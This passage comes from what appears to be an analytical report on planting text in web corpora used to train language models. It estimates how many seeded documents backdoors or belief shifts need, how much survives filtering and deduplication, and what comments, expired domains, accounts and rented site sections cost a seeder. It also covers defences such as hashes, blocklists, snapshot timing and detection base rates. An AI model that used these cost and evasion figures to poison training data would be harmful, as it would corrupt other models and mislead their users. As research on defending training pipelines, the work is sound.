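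The seeded text was also very repetitive. Forty passages of about 50 tokens make 2,000 tokens, so at a dose of 260,000 tokens the model saw each passage around 130 times. Five thousand separately written comments might work better or worse. The test compared the probabilities of two ready-made statements, which is a more sensitive measure than checking whether a model would recommend Citroën when a user asks about cars.

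Even if the result is sound, it may not apply to subjects that people write about a great deal. Citroën and Renault are famous, but few web pages argue directly about which is better. The vaccine result is more relevant because a million tokens of misinformation had an effect despite the large amount of honest text about vaccines. But the effect was small, and a result for 100 billion tokens doesn't show how much misinformation would be needed for two trillion.

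The number of documents needed to change a model's beliefs about AI is even harder to estimate, because none of these four experiments measured those beliefs. Graf and colleagues wrote comments meant to confuse a model about its own identity, but only checked whether the text survived filtering. If seeded text has to compete with existing text on the same subject, a seeder would need a lot of it to change what a model expects of AI in general, because so many people already write about AI. It might take far less to shape a model's beliefs about one newly named assistant.

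### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether changing a model's beliefs takes a constant number or a constant share of seeded documents, researchers would need to vary model size and corpus size separately, as Souly and colleagues did with their two smaller models, and also control the honest text. They could invent a few hundred products and write ten honest reviews for some, and a thousand or a hundred thousand for others. They would then add different numbers of separately written seeded reviews to see how many it takes to move a model's preference by ten points.

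For each product, researchers should run one version in which the number of honest reviews stays fixed as the corpus grows and another in which it grows with the corpus. If the number of seeded documents needed to change the model stays flat in both, honest text offers little protection. If it rises only when honest reviews increase, it depends on the seeder's share of the text on the subject. If it rises in both, the size of the whole corpus matters, and the older percentages were a better guide for beliefs than for backdoors.

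Testing this needn't be very expensive. The largest model in the brand experiment took about nine hours to train on four machines with Nvidia's H100 chips. A single training run can test hundreds of invented products, as long as they don't affect one another, so testing every combination of three model sizes and three corpus sizes three times would take 27 runs for each version.

Such small models couldn't show what happens with trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones work. A developer could do the same with harmless beliefs about invented products to learn how many documents it takes to change the model it sells.

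## How much filtering raises the seeder's costs

Filters raise a seeder's costs by lowering *p*, the inclusion probability. The most detailed estimate of *p* is 0.13 percent, which Graf and colleagues found for comments on other people's web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage between the web and the corpus.

### Comments, stage by stage

The table shows their results for the Dolma 3 pipeline. It adds the factor by which each stage multiplies the number of attempts the seeder needs, which is one divided by the share that gets through that stage.

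| Stage | Share that gets through | Attempts multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 29 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 1.4 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 3.5 |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 2.5 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 2.1 |
| All five | 0.13% | about 750 |

The first row contributes most to the total, but it isn't a filter, and a seeder's software can avoid it by skipping pages without comments. That cuts the multiplier to about 25 and the number of comments needed for a 250-document backdoor from about 190,000 to about 6,300. A seeder who writes in English can similarly avoid the language filters by skipping pages in other languages. Leaving out that row too reduces the number to about 2,600, though this is a rough figure because English pages may pass the other filters at a different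 rate from the rest.

Comment sections that require an account make seeding harder. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues list 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23 percent, let people post without an account. At that rate, software would have to search about 28,000 comment pages to find 6,300 open ones. Searching is cheap, but registering accounts to post on the other pages may not be. The appendix lists about sixty times as many comment pages as the main sample, from half as many crawl files, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the percentage is probably more useful than the totals.

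The seeder is unlikely to run out of pages. If 3.4 percent of the pages in a two-billion-page crawl have comments and 23 percent of those are open, the seeder has more than 15 million pages to use.

Graf and colleagues tested three automated ways of posting comments, and all three worked. They tested only on their own copies of WordPress, set to allow anonymous comments. WordPress runs 85 percent of the comment pages they listed. A real site's spam filter or moderator may delete the comment before a crawler sees it. The simulation also started from pages the crawler had already saved, whereas a real seeder has to wait for the crawler to come back. Filtering, moderation and the wait would each lower *p*, but nobody has measured by how much.

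### Other pipelines and a check against a real corpus

The estimate also covers only one open pipeline, and survival varies widely between pipelines. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of tools that opponents of AI have built to trap crawlers or spoil training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, supplies crawlers with fluent text and computer code containing deliberate errors. Its text had a survival rate of 50.8 percent in their reproduction of the pipeline for C4, an older open corpus, 13 percent in the one for FineWeb and 0.1 percent in the one for DCLM. A seeder using that text would need to plant about two documents for each one that survived in C4, and about a thousand for each one in DCLM. The test used whole pages, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for comments.

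Code passed the filters more easily. The researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code documents by hand and found errors, such as broken logic, in two-thirds of them. Yet 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. This result assumes that somebody uploads the poisoned code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their code.

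Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in a published corpus. Nepenthes, a "tarpit", keeps crawlers busy with an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had saved 36 pages from its developer's maze in two crawls used to build FineWeb, and the researchers found one of them in FineWeb. Their reproduced pipeline kept 3 percent of the maze pages they gave it, which predicts about one page in 36. One page is very little evidence, but it suggests that such simulations can roughly predict how much an open pipeline keeps.

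Many attempts fail before any filter runs. Reddit users had disclosed eight addresses as serving this sort of text, but five had none of it in Common Crawl in the first half of 2026. One of the five blocked AI crawlers, and another loaded its text with a script, so the saved page was empty. The tools' developers ran the three sites whose text did appear.

Advertisements are a case where *p* is zero. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, because nearly all the slots were empty containers that a script would fill later. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but about three-quarters of the slots held separate frames whose contents couldn't be read from the surrounding page. Some slots contained readable text, but it was all Google's topic suggestions or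 stray code. No budget for automated advertising would have put a sentence into the corpus, and this protection costs developers nothing. It doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves and which the study left out.

### Imitating good text

A seeder could try to raise *p* by writing text that quality classifiers score highly. The simplest classifiers learn which words and phrases distinguish the developer's examples of good text from ordinary web text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early version whose good examples included Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked from Reddit. Its ordinary examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

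DCLM's developers instead chose answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and responses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on Dolma 3, Dolma 3's developers trained their classifier on the same two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large Llama 3 model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades, because running the large one on a whole crawl would have cost too much. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3 or 4.

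None of these methods teaches a classifier to recognize seeded text. Several use chatbot answers as examples of good writing, and a seeder who has a chatbot write the text may produce something similar without trying. DCLM's classifier passed 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text, but only 11.2 percent of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. A rule-based filter, rather than the classifier, removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text in the reproduced DCLM pipeline. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that classifiers like these improve models partly by removing the worst text, not just by finding text that resembles the good examples. If so, seeded text may pass as long as it doesn't resemble the worst text.

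Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two other classifiers rose by about 0.4. At a threshold of 3, about 6 or 7 percent of the documents passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier only after being rewritten. If one in ten originals had passed, a gain of six percentage points would cut the number of attempts the seeder needs by more than a third. That reduction wouldn't make up for a filter that removes 99 percent of documents.

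Graf and colleagues found no such gain for comments. They asked GPT-4.1 to write comments that made false claims, defamed public figures or confused a model about its own identity. They ran the resulting pages through the pipeline, told GPT-4.1 which ones had survived and asked it to improve the next batch. Several rounds of this feedback didn't significantly raise survival.

The two results are compatible, because a filter scores the whole page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote entire documents, whereas the comments in the main simulation by Graf and colleagues averaged under 40 words on pages that other people had written. If the article above a comment is low quality, better wording in the comment won't get the page through the filter. The possible gain from better wording may also have been small. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared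 with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments, so matching the original comments would reduce the number of attempts needed by only about a quarter.

Imitation is therefore more useful to someone who controls whole pages, such as the operator of a network of news sites. But a style that suits one classifier may not suit another. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), on a corpus built by Nvidia, compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DCLM's. Of the thousand web domains that contributed the most highly rated documents according to each, only 368 were on both lists. Such disagreement makes it harder to seed several developers' corpora with the same text. It can also help a seeder, because Nvidia combined classifiers to find more good documents, so a page that one rates poorly may still be included if another rates it well.

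A very high score can get a document repeated in training, not just included. The Olmo 3 developers repeated the best-scoring web text up to seven times, so the model could see one seeded document seven times. The 250-document experiment didn't test whether seven copies of one document affect a model as much as seven different documents.

### Varying the wording

Removing duplicates is very effective against a seeder who publishes the same page over and over, because a thousand identical pages would end up as one. The Olmo 3 developers first deleted exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the documents left after the rule-based filters. They then deleted near-copies, which made up 23 percent of what remained, and finally long passages that occurred in more than one place.

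Seeders can get around deduplication by generating fresh text each time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that one homemade tarpit reused a small stock of pages at many addresses, so 179 saved copies contained only 55 different documents. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain produce new text for each address or request, and deduplication would have removed only 16 of their 525 saved pages.

Varied wording is also cheap. Alber and colleagues paid $5 to generate their 2,000 false medical articles, or a quarter of a cent each. At that price, 6,300 differently worded comments would cost about $16, and probably less because comments are much shorter. Placing them would cost about $2,500 at 40 cents each, the price in the invented example in the first section. The seeder therefore has little reason to reuse wording. Comments may not even need varied wording, because the near-copy check compares whole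 pages and the pages around the comments already differ. That would explain why duplicate removal made no difference in the simulation.

Some developers also remove documents that have similar meanings but different wording. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this after removing near-copies. In principle, this pipeline could catch a thousand paraphrases of one seeded article. But honest reviews of the same car also resemble one another, so a developer who set the similarity threshold low enough to catch loose paraphrases would also remove many of the honest reviews.

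### When the developer rewrites the text

When developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, the rephrasing also changes any seeded text. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filters. They planted four kinds of text and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and text meant to teach it to repeat its instructions survived in 1 percent. But the planted claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. For text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70 percent of documents but the trigger phrase in only 6.7 percent. A model might still learn from the harmful answers in documents without the trigger, but it couldn't learn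 from those documents to associate the answers with the trigger.

How much rewriting raises the seeder's costs therefore depends on what is being seeded. It multiplies the number of documents needed by about 1.5 for brand claims, 15 for the trigger phrase and more than 80 for gibberish. The 250-document backdoor used gibberish, so that attack would need more than half a million posted comments instead of 6,300. The increase would be small for a propagandist or marketer. A developer who trained on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones would lose even the protection against gibberish.

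### The multiplier

The same calculation works for any filter. Suppose a developer adds one that removes a share *f* of the seeded documents that would otherwise get in. The inclusion probability falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *f*), so the expected number of attempts rises from *n*/*p* to

*n*/(*p* × (1 − *f*)).

The seeder has to make 1/(1 − *f*) times as many attempts.

The number of attempts a seeder needs is inversely proportional to the share of seeded documents the filter misses. A filter that removes half of them doubles the number of attempts. Improving a filter from 90 to 95 percent also doubles it, and improving one from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies it by ten. A developer can't raise the removal rate indefinitely, because a stricter filter also discards more good text.

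The seeder's cost depends on the price of each comment. If a new filter removes 99 percent of the seeder's comments, the seeder needs about 630,000 instead of 6,300. They would cost $6,300 at one cent each and $252,000 at 40 cents each. If the filter removes 99.9 percent, the seeder needs 6.3 million comments, equal to around 40 percent of the number of open comment pages estimated above, and spam on that scale would be hard to hide.

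However, the multiplier can exaggerate the cost if the filter removes documents for a flaw that the seeder can fix. A single rule requiring most words to contain a letter accounted for 97.2 percent of the Poison Fountain text that failed the filters. The rule removed an even larger share of real technical documentation, so it was detecting style rather than errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also rebuilt the homemade tarpit and changed only superficial features of its pages. Some versions passed the FineWeb pipeline more than 90 percent of the time and others almost never, though the text was meaningless in all of them. A seeder whose pages fail for such a reason doesn't need a hundred times as many pages. One revision may be enough, and it costs the same however many pages follow. But the seeder first has to find out why the pages failed, which is easy with a public filter and hard with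 a private one.

### When documents fail together

The multiplier can also make seeding look easier than it is. Suppose a seeder needs 250 documents and faces a filter that removes 90 percent, with no other losses. The formula gives 2,500 attempts. If the filter catches each document independently, between about 220 and 280 will almost always survive. But if all 2,500 are on one domain, and the developer has a 90 percent chance of blocking that domain, the seeder ends up with nothing nine times out of ten and with all 2,500 the rest of the time, which still averages 250. Publishing another 10,000 pages on the same domain doesn't improve the seeder's chances.

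This seeder needs more domains. If a developer blocks each one independently with probability *f*, the chance of losing all *k* of them is *f*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *f* is 90 percent, the seeder needs 29 domains for a 95 percent chance that at least one survives, and when *f* is 99 percent, it needs 299. Each domain must also hold the full 250 pages in case it is the only one left. Pages are cheap to generate, but the seeder must now buy hundreds of domains and get crawlers to visit them.

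Even this assumes that the domains have nothing in common. A developer who finds a link between them, such as the Pravda sites' shared server, could drop the entire network at once. If the chance of that is 60 percent, the seeder's chance of success can't exceed 40 percent, however many domains the network has. Unless developers share what they find, a seeder who needs to influence only one of several has better odds, because one developer may miss a link that another catches.

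Ordinary quality filters also produce some of this clustering, even when no one is looking for a campaign. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) used ten classifiers to score about three million pages from 532,628 hosts (roughly, individual websites). Differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores, and differences among pages on the same host accounted for the rest. A site whose first few pages score badly will therefore tend to score badly overall, though many of its pages may still pass.

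Suppose that decisions to keep or drop pages cluster as strongly as the scores, with half the variation between sites. If a seeder spread 1,000 pages evenly over ten sites, then by the standard formula for clustered samples, the share that survives would be as unpredictable as if there were only about 20 independent pages. Pass-or-fail decisions probably cluster less than scores do, so this overstates the effect, but it would still be a mistake to count all 1,000 pages as independent attempts.

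Crawlers could make the clustering stronger. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each host, score them and then fetch more from the hosts that score best. In his simulations, this collected between 1.7 and 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. Under such a policy, a crawler might skip most of a seeder's junk site after seeing three pages, before any filter ran. But it would crawl further into a site whose first three pages scored well, so any seeded text deeper in that site would be more likely to reach the pipeline. That would make an established site with a good record more valuable to a seeder than a new domain.

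## The price of borrowed reputation

Alber and colleagues paid a quarter of a cent for each of their false articles. When text costs that little, a seeder spends most of the money on getting it onto a site that crawlers visit and developers keep in their training data. A new domain that nobody links to has little reputation. Its owner can build one over time, buy an old domain or a link, or publish on someone else's well-regarded site.

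### Where standing counts

Search engines rank pages partly by who links to them, but training pipelines mostly don't. According to Ostendorff, the filters behind large corpora use only a page's text, apart from blocking whole domains and selecting pages linked on social media. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) selected documents by their site's position in the web's link network. Selecting by PageRank, which scores a site by how many important sites link to it, didn't improve their models. Models trained on a mixture of half well-connected and half poorly connected sites did improve, averaging 41.4 percent on 23 tests, against 39.8 percent for models trained on randomly chosen text. A developer who adopted that mixture would have no reason to prefer famous sites to obscure ones.

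Links matter more to the crawler. Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, on the organization's forum, that its crawler works from a list of known addresses. A site's harmonic centrality rank limits how many of its addresses can be on the list, and an address drops off if the crawler hasn't come across it for 13 months. Replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, Nagel added that the rank also sets how many pages the crawler samples from each domain, so it may sample only a few pages from a poorly ranked site that has a thousand.

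A high rank doesn't guarantee that the crawler will save a particular page. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive because its crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers. According to metehanai's *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, published in a search consultant's newsletter, the thousand biggest websites block this crawler more often than any other crawler. Ostendorff estimated that one crawl in early 2024 missed 58 million good pages whose addresses it already knew. Half of them were on hosts where it had fetched under 20 percent of the known pages, and news publishers had a disproportionate share. If a seeder pays a hypothetical $100 to place an article on such a site, and the crawler has a one-in-five chance of saving it, each saved article costs $500 on average before any filter runs.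 Later crawls would give the article more chances.

Blocklists can exclude a site with a bad reputation but can't give a site a good one. Many pipelines use the UT1 list, which schools use to control internet access. Fabrice Prigent maintains it and updates it two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million addresses, about 4.5 million of them adult sites and most of the rest phishing or malware. In the *FLUX* (2026) pipeline, the UT1 list removed only 0.26 percent of a sample from a 2025 crawl. A new domain full of car reviews or war news would normally pass, so these lists mainly affect a seeder who buys an old domain with a bad reputation.

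### Expired domains

Domain names are leased, so if the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and the links that point to it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this left many popular image datasets open to tampering. To save storage and avoid privacy and copyright problems, the maintainers of these datasets publish a list of image addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Somebody who buys an expired domain on the list can put any image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image under the old caption.

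In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and which of those a registrar was offering for sale. The table gives their results for eight datasets. The last column shows the minimum share of the images that a buyer could control for $1,000 by first buying the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
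|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but even a new one can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1 percent of it by spending $1,000 on expired domains.

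The first 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,800 images, cost no more than $60 a year, or roughly a seventh of a cent per image. With $1,000 to spend, the average rises to as much as half a cent, because a buyer takes the cheapest images first.

An attack of this kind only works on people who download the images after the purchase. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests sent to them. In six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, for each of ten targets, using only addresses on domains that cost under $1,000 in total. The model they trained on this copy gave six of the ten target images the wrong label they had chosen. A similar attack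 made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless images as unsafe.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. In the one suspicious case, a speculator had bought the domain and was serving advertisements from it.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a code computed from the image, so it no longer matches if the image changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. Checking stops the attack but also discards harmless images that have been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The checks are therefore optional, and three more datasets were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. The paper's reviewers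 objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

Text from Common Crawl is less vulnerable to this attack, because the archive stores copies of pages and a domain's buyer can't change them. The buyer does get a better position in future crawls, for as long as other sites keep linking to the domain. That position may last a while, since Ostendorff found correlations of at least 0.85 between sites' ranks in link data up to about 15 months apart. Hashes would not help, because legitimate pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues don't have a general fix for Common Crawl and describe any judgment about which domains to trust as ad hoc.

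### What an old domain costs

The price of an old domain varies widely between marketplaces. Dynadot, a registrar with its own marketplace, reports a median sale price of $18.87 for the second quarter of 2026. On Sedo, a larger resale market for valuable names, the median rose from $550 to $800 in 2025 and the average was about $2,750, according to SIDN's *Global Domain Report 2026*. Sedo buyers are paying much of that for the name itself, as with gx.com, which sold for $1.2 million. A seeder would be paying for the links to the domain and doesn't need a memorable name.

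Sellers also know that links are valuable. GoDaddy shows bidders in its domain auctions each domain's authority scores and a sample of the best sites linking to it. It tells buyers that authority and links take years to build, and that a domain with both can rank faster than a new one. A seeder is therefore less likely to find a well-linked domain for $19, but can still look for domains whose names nobody else wants.

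The seeder in the last section's example needed 29 domains if each had a 90 percent chance of being lost, and 299 if the chance was 99 percent. At Dynadot's median price, 29 domains would cost about $550 and 299 about $5,600. At Sedo's, they would cost $23,200 and $239,200. Whether blocklists deter a seeder may therefore depend on how good a domain must be for a crawler to visit it often enough, which nobody seems to have measured.

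The alternative is to register a new domain and wait. At an assumed $15 a year, keeping 29 domains for three years costs about $1,300. But waiting achieves little unless the domains gain links in the meantime, because crawl rank depends on links and the filters described so far don't check a domain's age. The delay is a bigger drawback than the expense. A propagandist's version of this year's war may be useless in three years. Somebody who wants to change what future models output about animal welfare would lose much less by waiting.

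### Paid and earned links

Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank partly because harmonic centrality is harder to inflate with link farms, which are groups of sites that exist to link to one another. For each domain, the measure adds up 1/*d* over all the other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. Suppose there are 100 million domains and a well-connected site is three links from nearly all of them. A new domain that gets a link from this site is four links from nearly all of them and scores about 25 million. If its only links come from a farm of a thousand otherwise isolated domains, it scores about a thousand.

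The protection against farms therefore doesn't stop a seeder who can get one good link. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) tells search marketers that a single link from the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites. Burns works for Common Crawl, and the marketers he describes already use a free tool that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains. They hope that more frequent crawling will put more of their text in training data, but deduplication removes many of the extra copies.

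The formula treats paid and earned links alike. A paid link is quicker to get, but it may disappear when the payments stop, and a site that sells links to anyone may attract investigators. Earning a link may take months, because the seeder has to produce something that the owner of a central site wants to cite. Once several sites have linked to the seeder's site, a defender can undo the effect only by persuading them to remove their links or by changing how the crawler ranks sites. Buying an expired domain may be the cheapest way to get earned links, since it often comes with those that the previous owner earned.

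Links can also help defenders. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which features of a site's links identified web spam better than its text alone did. Developers who filter only on text could add link data, which is free to download.

### Accounts

Forums and social networks often ask a new user to confirm a phone number. Sellers supply numbers for this purpose. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an index that tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The researchers launched it in December 2025 with a year of data from four sellers. A confirmation typically cost under 30 cents, according to The Jerusalem Post, which quotes co-author Jon Roozenbeek calling the costs "absolutely trivial."

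The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for LinkedIn and TikTok, and 12 cents for Amazon. The averages were higher for WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram (89 cents), which show users' phone numbers to others.

At these prices, accounts are cheap even for an attack that needs thousands of them. The comment attack in the last section required posting about 6,300 comments. If every comment needed a new account at 30 cents, the accounts would cost about $1,900. If each account lasted ten comments before a moderator banned it, the total would be about $190.

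The index gives the price of a phone check for a new account. It doesn't price established accounts with years of ordinary posts, which would be worth more on a forum where people distrust newcomers. A seeder could instead build up a history, and a hundred innocuous posts at a quarter of a cent each would cost 25 cents to write. As with domains, the main burden would be the wait, and a ban would mean starting again.

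### Other people's sites

Many sites accept text from outsiders. Press-release wires charge companies to distribute their announcements to news sites. A model can later recall details from those announcements, as DFRLab found with Llama. Forums, blogging platforms and code repositories usually charge nothing. Some news publishers rent out whole sections, such as coupon pages, which appear under the same domain as the journalism.

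A respected host's name brings links that attract the crawler and makes a developer reluctant to block the domain, though it won't get a page through a filter that checks only text. RefinedWeb's developers found that their blocklist was too broad when they tested it on 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. Fewer than a hundred wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, accounted for a significant part of what it removed, so the developers took them off the list.

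Suppose a blogging platform contributes a million pages to a corpus and 250 of them are seeded. A developer who drops the platform loses about 4,000 other pages for every seeded one. Blocking individual blogs would remove far fewer of those other pages, but the FLUX pipeline compares only the registered domain with its blocklist, so it can't separate one blog from the rest if they share a domain. Dropping Wikipedia or GitHub would be an even greater loss, because developers particularly want encyclopedia articles and code.

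Developers therefore depend on the host to remove bad text, usually without paying for it. On Wikipedia, volunteers do this work. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of reversions on the English edition and found that about half came within five minutes of the edit and about 90 percent within a day. These reversions protect readers better than models, because developers train on periodic snapshots taken at predictable times, and a snapshot can include a false edit even if an editor removes it within the hour. The 6.5 percent estimate mentioned earlier is based on this. Of the other language editions examined, 63 percent were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate for them was 8.2 percent and the highest 25.3 percent. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

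Defending a snapshot needn't cost much. If Wikipedia saved its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5 percent of them would be safe from a badly timed or randomly timed edit. Holding the snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth of what remains after five minutes. Both methods rely on editors recognizing the edit as vandalism. Forum moderators look for posts that annoy their users, so a polite, plausible recommendation of Citroën might last for years.

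A publisher that rents out a section has even less reason to act, since removing the tenant's pages would lose it the rent. The publisher is paid for taking the risk, but some of the harm falls on developers and their users.

Spreading text over several hosts gives a seeder some protection against a block or a vigilant moderator, and it gets around the crawler's limit on pages from each domain. But the seeder then has to manage more accounts, pay more fees and follow more sets of house rules. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could force seeders to spread their text by trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. However, a press-release wire can put one company's claim on many sites for a single fee, so developers would have to count independent sources, not just sites.

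### Google's rules

Google has tried to make borrowed reputation less valuable. In 2024 it banned buying expired domains mainly to help low-value pages rank well in search. It also banned "site reputation abuse," in which outsiders' pages are placed on an established site to exploit its ranking. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a medical site that hosts a page promoting online casinos.

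Google began enforcing the second rule in May 2024 with manual penalties. Some sites removed their coupon sections or hid them from search engines, and about a week later Google was lifting penalties, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving the pages elsewhere on the same domain wouldn't solve the problem and might lead to broader action. Moving them to another established site could break the rule there too.

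Google began enforcing its site reputation abuse policy in Europe in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes a German coupon search in which outsiders' pages on news sites had ranked highly, then vanished from the top results. The German media company ActMeraki complained in April that the policy was hurting revenue, and The Current reports that other publishers' groups had similar concerns. In November the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission's monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news publishers' sites when they included content from commercial partners. Google called the investigation "misguided" and said the policy was meant to fight spam.

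Google faced a possible fine of up to 10 percent of its global revenue. It offered concessions in May 2026, as The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reports, and changed its enforcement that August. Since August 30, penalties have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks on its own merits. Publishers can ask for a review and, in some cases, take a dispute to mediation. The penalties still apply outside Europe.

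A page that Google demotes, or that a publisher hides from Google's index, stays on the web and may still be available to a crawler that collects training data. Google's rules therefore affect corpus seeders mainly by changing the supply and price of places to publish. If a publisher closes its rented section, a seeder has one fewer place to publish. If the publisher keeps the section but marketers stop bidding for it, the rent may fall, which benefits a seeder who doesn't care about search rankings.

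There is little evidence that the rules have changed prices. At Dynadot, the median domain sold for $18.85 in the second quarter of 2025 and $18.87 a year later. That comparison doesn't cover 2024, and few of those buyers may have cared about links. The rise in Sedo's median could reflect demand for better names. DSAD Newsletter's *How Much Does GoDaddy Make From These Expired Auctions* (2025) tracked $4.9 million of bids in GoDaddy's auctions of expiring domains in September 2025, so that market was still active 18 months after the rule on expired domains took effect. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare domains with similar names but different links, before and after March 2024.

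The European compromise may be more useful to developers as an example. A developer could likewise judge a rented section separately from its host, scoring or blocking a newspaper's coupon pages while keeping its journalism. This would take away much of what the tenant pays for, but the developer would first have to know which pages outsiders had written.

### What a defender can take back

An expired domain loses most of its value once a developer recognizes it as part of a campaign and blocks it, so the cost per document depends on how many documents the domain supplies before then. An $800 domain costs 40 cents per document if it supplies 2,000 documents before the developer blocks it, and $40 per document if it supplies only 20.

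Accounts are easier to lose and cheaper to replace. A ban stops further posts, and the host may delete the old ones, but neither affects the copies in earlier crawls or Wikipedia snapshots. A developer who learns about the ban can still remove those copies before training, but few hosts publish lists of banned accounts that would make this easy.

Paid links and rented sections depend on a seller, who can end the arrangement if a search engine or a journalist makes it embarrassing. Earned links and a good host's name are much harder to take away, because innocent people also benefit from them. A developer who wants to keep Wikipedia, GitHub or a large forum in the training data has to find the seeded documents one by one.

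## Screening trillions of tokens for a few hundred documents

Seeded documents are hard to find individually, partly because they are so rare. If only a few thousand documents in a corpus of billions are seeded, even a very accurate detector will flag far more ordinary documents than seeded ones. This makes it impractical for people to check the flagged documents, but it matters much less if the developer is willing to delete them all unread.

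### Why most flags are wrong

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem in computer security. It opens with a medical example in which one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is right 99 percent of the time, for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People usually guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, the share of the population that has the disease.

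For a corpus, the base rate *b* is the share of documents that are seeded. Let *d* be the share of seeded documents that the detector flags and *w* the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged document is seeded is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *w*).

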